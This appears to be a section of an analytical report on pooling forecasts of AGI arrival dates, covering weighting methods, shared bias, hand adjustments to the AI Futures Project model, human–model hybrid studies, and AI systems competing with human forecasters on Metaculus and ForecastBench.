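Nobody can calculate the Bates–Granger weight for AGI dates, because none of the errors are known. Even where forecasters have a track record, weights estimated from it often do worse than an equal-weight average.

Suppose two independent forecasts have typical errors of 5 and 6 years. The best weights give a pooled error of 3.84 years and equal weights give 3.91, a difference of less than a month. Badly estimated weights can add much more error than that. If two forecasters are equally accurate, with typical errors of 5 years each, and we estimate their weights from ten resolved questions, one forecaster's estimated weight could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. At either end of that range, the pooled error is 4.1 years, compared with 3.5 for equal weights. Estimated weights are therefore worth using only when one forecast is clearly better or the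 record is long.

In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Blattberg and Hoch compared statistical models with managers on five business forecasting tasks. Combining the two beat either alone on every task, and on average explained nine percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two. As a rule of thumb, they recommended weighting model and manager equally. Pooling should help most in cases like this, where managers have information that isn't in the company's database. It should help less with AI forecasters who mainly read the modellers' posts, because they add less new information.

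Pooling can't remove a bias that the model and the crowd share. If both give dates that are five years too late, any weighted average of those dates is also five years too late. An average can be more accurate than both forecasts only when the truth lies between them. Cotra and the 2022 superforecasters both expected effective compute to grow much more slowly than it did, so any average of their growth rates would also have been too slow.

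### Merging people and models in an epidemic

McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, combined human and computer forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States. Each month from January to June 2021, they asked people on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, another forecasting platform, to predict how many cases and deaths the country would report in a single week, two or three weeks ahead. They collected forecasts from 391 people and 46 computational models, then took a weighted average of the forecasts at each quantile, such as the median and the quartiles.

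Individual people did worse than individual models, but the pooled crowd did about as well as the pooled models. Adding people's forecasts to the models' improved the forecasts of cases, but either didn't help or worsened the forecasts of deaths. The German and Polish study found a similar pattern. Adding people to a pool of models seems to help mainly when they know something the models don't.

McAndrew and colleagues also compared equal weights with weights based on past accuracy, and neither was consistently better. With one method of filling in missing forecasts, accuracy weights made the combined forecast worse for cases and better for deaths. The average person had skipped 71% of the forecasts by the models' deadline, which left very little record for estimating weights.

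Shared error limited the gains from combining forecasts here too. In each of the six months, the crowd's and the models' median forecasts of cases were either both too high or both too low. Averaging the two medians could therefore never have given a more accurate forecast than the better one, although it would have limited the error for anyone who might have picked the worse one. The study covers only twelve outcomes, all from a period when the epidemic was mostly shrinking, so it is better evidence about the difficulties of pooling than about how much pooling helps.

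### Adjusting the model by hand

The AI Futures Project's model uses three methods to set the threshold for an Automated Coder. It combines their results in a weighted linear average, which suits the problem because the methods reflect competing ideas about what to measure. The forecasters make any adjustments by hand afterward.

Halstead's adjustment lowered the model's chance of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. Averaging the model's forecasts with those of a hypothetical sceptic would give the same result if the model had 80% of the weight and the sceptic gave about a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Restating an adjustment this way makes it easier to debate, because readers can ask whether the sceptic's forecasts are reasonable and whether they should get 20% of the weight.

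He gave reasons for both an earlier and a later date. Early test results suggested that AI was already as good as human experts at choosing some experiments, and the model's projections of spending on chips were out of date. Both would make the date earlier. But AI's poor judgment or unreliable behaviour could become the main obstacle to automating coding, and there might be problems he hadn't thought of. He also checked this adjustment for double counting, noting that the trend in coding uplift should already reflect the obstacles so far.

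Halstead also carried his adjustment through to later milestones. Suppose 700 of 1,000 simulations reach an Automated Coder by January 2030. To lower the probability from 70% to 60%, he can weight each of those 700 simulations by about 0.86 and each of the other 300 by about 1.33. The weights still add up to 1,000, and the forecast for any later milestone in the simulations shifts accordingly. Adjusting only the headline date would have left the forecasts inconsistent with one another.

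Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier. He had judged that events were unfolding at about 75% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, which implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027. Lifland defended his later date by saying that a similar allowance for unknown flaws had served him well before. The group's earlier model had produced a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own published forecast was 2030. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. But in November he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027, which implied that the model's date had been closer.

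The main weakness of adjusting a model's forecast by hand is that an adjustment with no specific fact behind it may only make the forecast worse, as with managers' changes to sales forecasts. The forecaster who makes the adjustment also chose many of the model's parameters, so a preference for early or late dates can affect the result twice. The AI Futures Project publishes the model's output next to the adjusted forecast, which at least makes it possible to score the adjustments later.

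### Giving the model a crowd's inputs

Hadshar's work with the 2022 tournament is the clearest example of putting a crowd's estimates into a model of AI progress. The method suits cases where people know the parts of a problem better than the whole. A chip engineer, for example, may have a well-informed view of next year's chip prices but no particular insight into AGI. Forecasts of prices and spending also resolve within a year or two, so an analyst can check them and replace the bad ones.

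The result depends on when the analyst pools the forecasts. Suppose effective compute has to grow by a factor of a trillion. One forecaster expects it to grow twofold each year, and another expects twentyfold growth each year. The first forecast implies a wait of 40 years and the second a wait of 9.

| Method | Years until the milestone |
|---|---|
| Average the growth rates (11-fold a year), then run the model | 11.5 |
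| Take the geometric mean of the growth rates (6.3-fold), then run the model | 15 |
| Run the model for each person, then average the answers | 24.5 |

An analyst could therefore publish dates 13 years apart using the same two forecasts and the same model. It seems best to run the model separately for each person and pool the resulting distributions, because this keeps each person's inputs together. If people who expect high spending also expect fast progress in algorithms, running the model once on median inputs would not show how far apart their dates are.

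This method's main flaw is that it never tests the model's structure. If affordable computation isn't enough to produce AGI, better estimates of spending can't help, and forecasters who reject the model can't express that by estimating its inputs. It is therefore useful to ask them for the final date as well, as the tournament did.

### Showing people the model first

The largest test of letting forecasters see a model came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes one team's entry, which covered 398 questions over eight months in 2019. A typical question was what petrol would cost in Nairobi that November.

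The team randomly assigned 547 people to three versions of its website. One showed past data, another added a statistical model's forecast where there was one, and the third also let people change the model's settings. A separate control group of 538 people used a different site with no data charts or model forecasts. The team's best hybrid forecast had an average Brier score of 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the best pool of the control group. (The competition used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2.)

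That is an improvement of about 10%, but most of it came from adding more people rather than adding the model. The winning method pooled people from both groups, so it had about twice as many forecasters as the control. The team attributes 31% of the improvement to a better rule for pooling people's forecasts, 66% to adding the hybrid site's forecasters, and 3% to adding the model's forecasts.

A fairer comparison is limited to questions for which the team's strongest model was available. On those questions, the pooled forecasts of people who had seen model forecasts scored 6% better than those of people who hadn't, and adding the model's forecasts directly to the pool improved scores by 2% to 3%. Neither gain was statistically significant by itself. Seeing the model's forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones, and people rarely used the tools for changing the model.

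The best method gave a model forecast the weight of eight average people on questions with a clear data series, and four on other questions. If everyone has equal weight, a model that counts as eight people gets half the total weight when eight people have answered and a tenth when 72 have. This seems sensible because a model should matter most when few people have considered a question. In the team's simulations, including the model also helped keep the pool accurate as the team removed more human forecasts.

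People who see the same model may all make the same mistake. Benjamin and colleagues worried that people who trusted the models too much would stop contributing their own information, so they gave some participants about half an hour of training on how the models worked and when to doubt them. The trained forecasters were about half a standard deviation more accurate than the untrained ones.

*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage et al., 2021) proposed a related method that doesn't use a model, in which technical experts and experts in policy and technology adoption revise a forecast in turn. In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on political, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who didn't. Technology experts are usually overconfident, so wider ranges are probably an improvement, but the pilot couldn't show that the forecasts were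 more accurate.

Showing a forecaster someone else's forecast also helps when the forecaster is an AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which language models became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast. Averaging the human and AI forecasts worked even better. Organisers of AI timelines surveys could get both benefits by asking people for a date, showing them a model's forecast, and asking again. They could combine the first answers with the model's forecast without counting the model twice, and the difference between the first and second answers would show how much the model had influenced people.

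### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast well enough to be included in a combined forecast. Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of AI forecasting systems, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. In this comparison, a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
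| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest difference is far too small to be statistically significant. Individual humans still ranked highest, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot, but bots took four of the top ten places, up from one in the spring.

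Equal weights work well among forecasters of similar skill, but adding weaker forecasters can make the pooled forecast worse. In the spring tournament, according to Metaculus, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and most teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more to a combined forecast than a stronger one that repeats what the pool already contains, as the Bates–Granger formula implies. Forecasts from the most advanced models can be highly correlated, according to research that *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reviews. One developer in the Metaculus tournament included Grok in his bot because its forecasts were less correlated with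 those of the other models.

Results from ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, which isn't how they do their best work. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

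A high score also doesn't prove that a system would improve a combined forecast. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that copied the price would therefore score well but add nothing to a pool that already included the market. But *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that although its system was less accurate than market prices on a separate set of questions, combining the two beat the prices alone, so the system did have some information of its own.

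Studies that pool human and AI judgments have found conflicting results. Abels and Lenaerts (2025) tested groups of 2 to 16 and found that mixed groups beat both all-human and all-AI ones. They attribute this to individual AIs being more accurate and people being more varied. But *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a tournament about new business ventures, pooling the best human with the best AI gave worse predictions than using that AI alone. This comparison favors the AI, because nobody knew beforehand which AI would be best.

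None of these tests covers forecasts of AGI. Alexander points out that AI forecasters have a track record on questions such as who will win an election, but much less of one on long-term changes to society or very unusual events. When he asked two systems for the chance of a cryptographically verified treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, they gave 1% and 2.2%. He wasn't sure they deserved more trust on this than well-informed people.

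An AI's forecast of when AGI will arrive would probably also repeat what the models and crowds have already published. The problem could grow as more human forecasters ask AI for help. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes an AI used this way as a new kind of social influence, a single source that many people consult in private. A thousand forecasters who had all asked the same system might look independent while sharing its errors.

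AI forecasters could be more useful for estimating a model's inputs. One system that Alexander tried took five minutes and cost $8 per forecast, so a modeller could ask it every month about chip prices, training costs and benchmark scores. Most of these questions would resolve soon enough for the modeller to check the system's accuracy.
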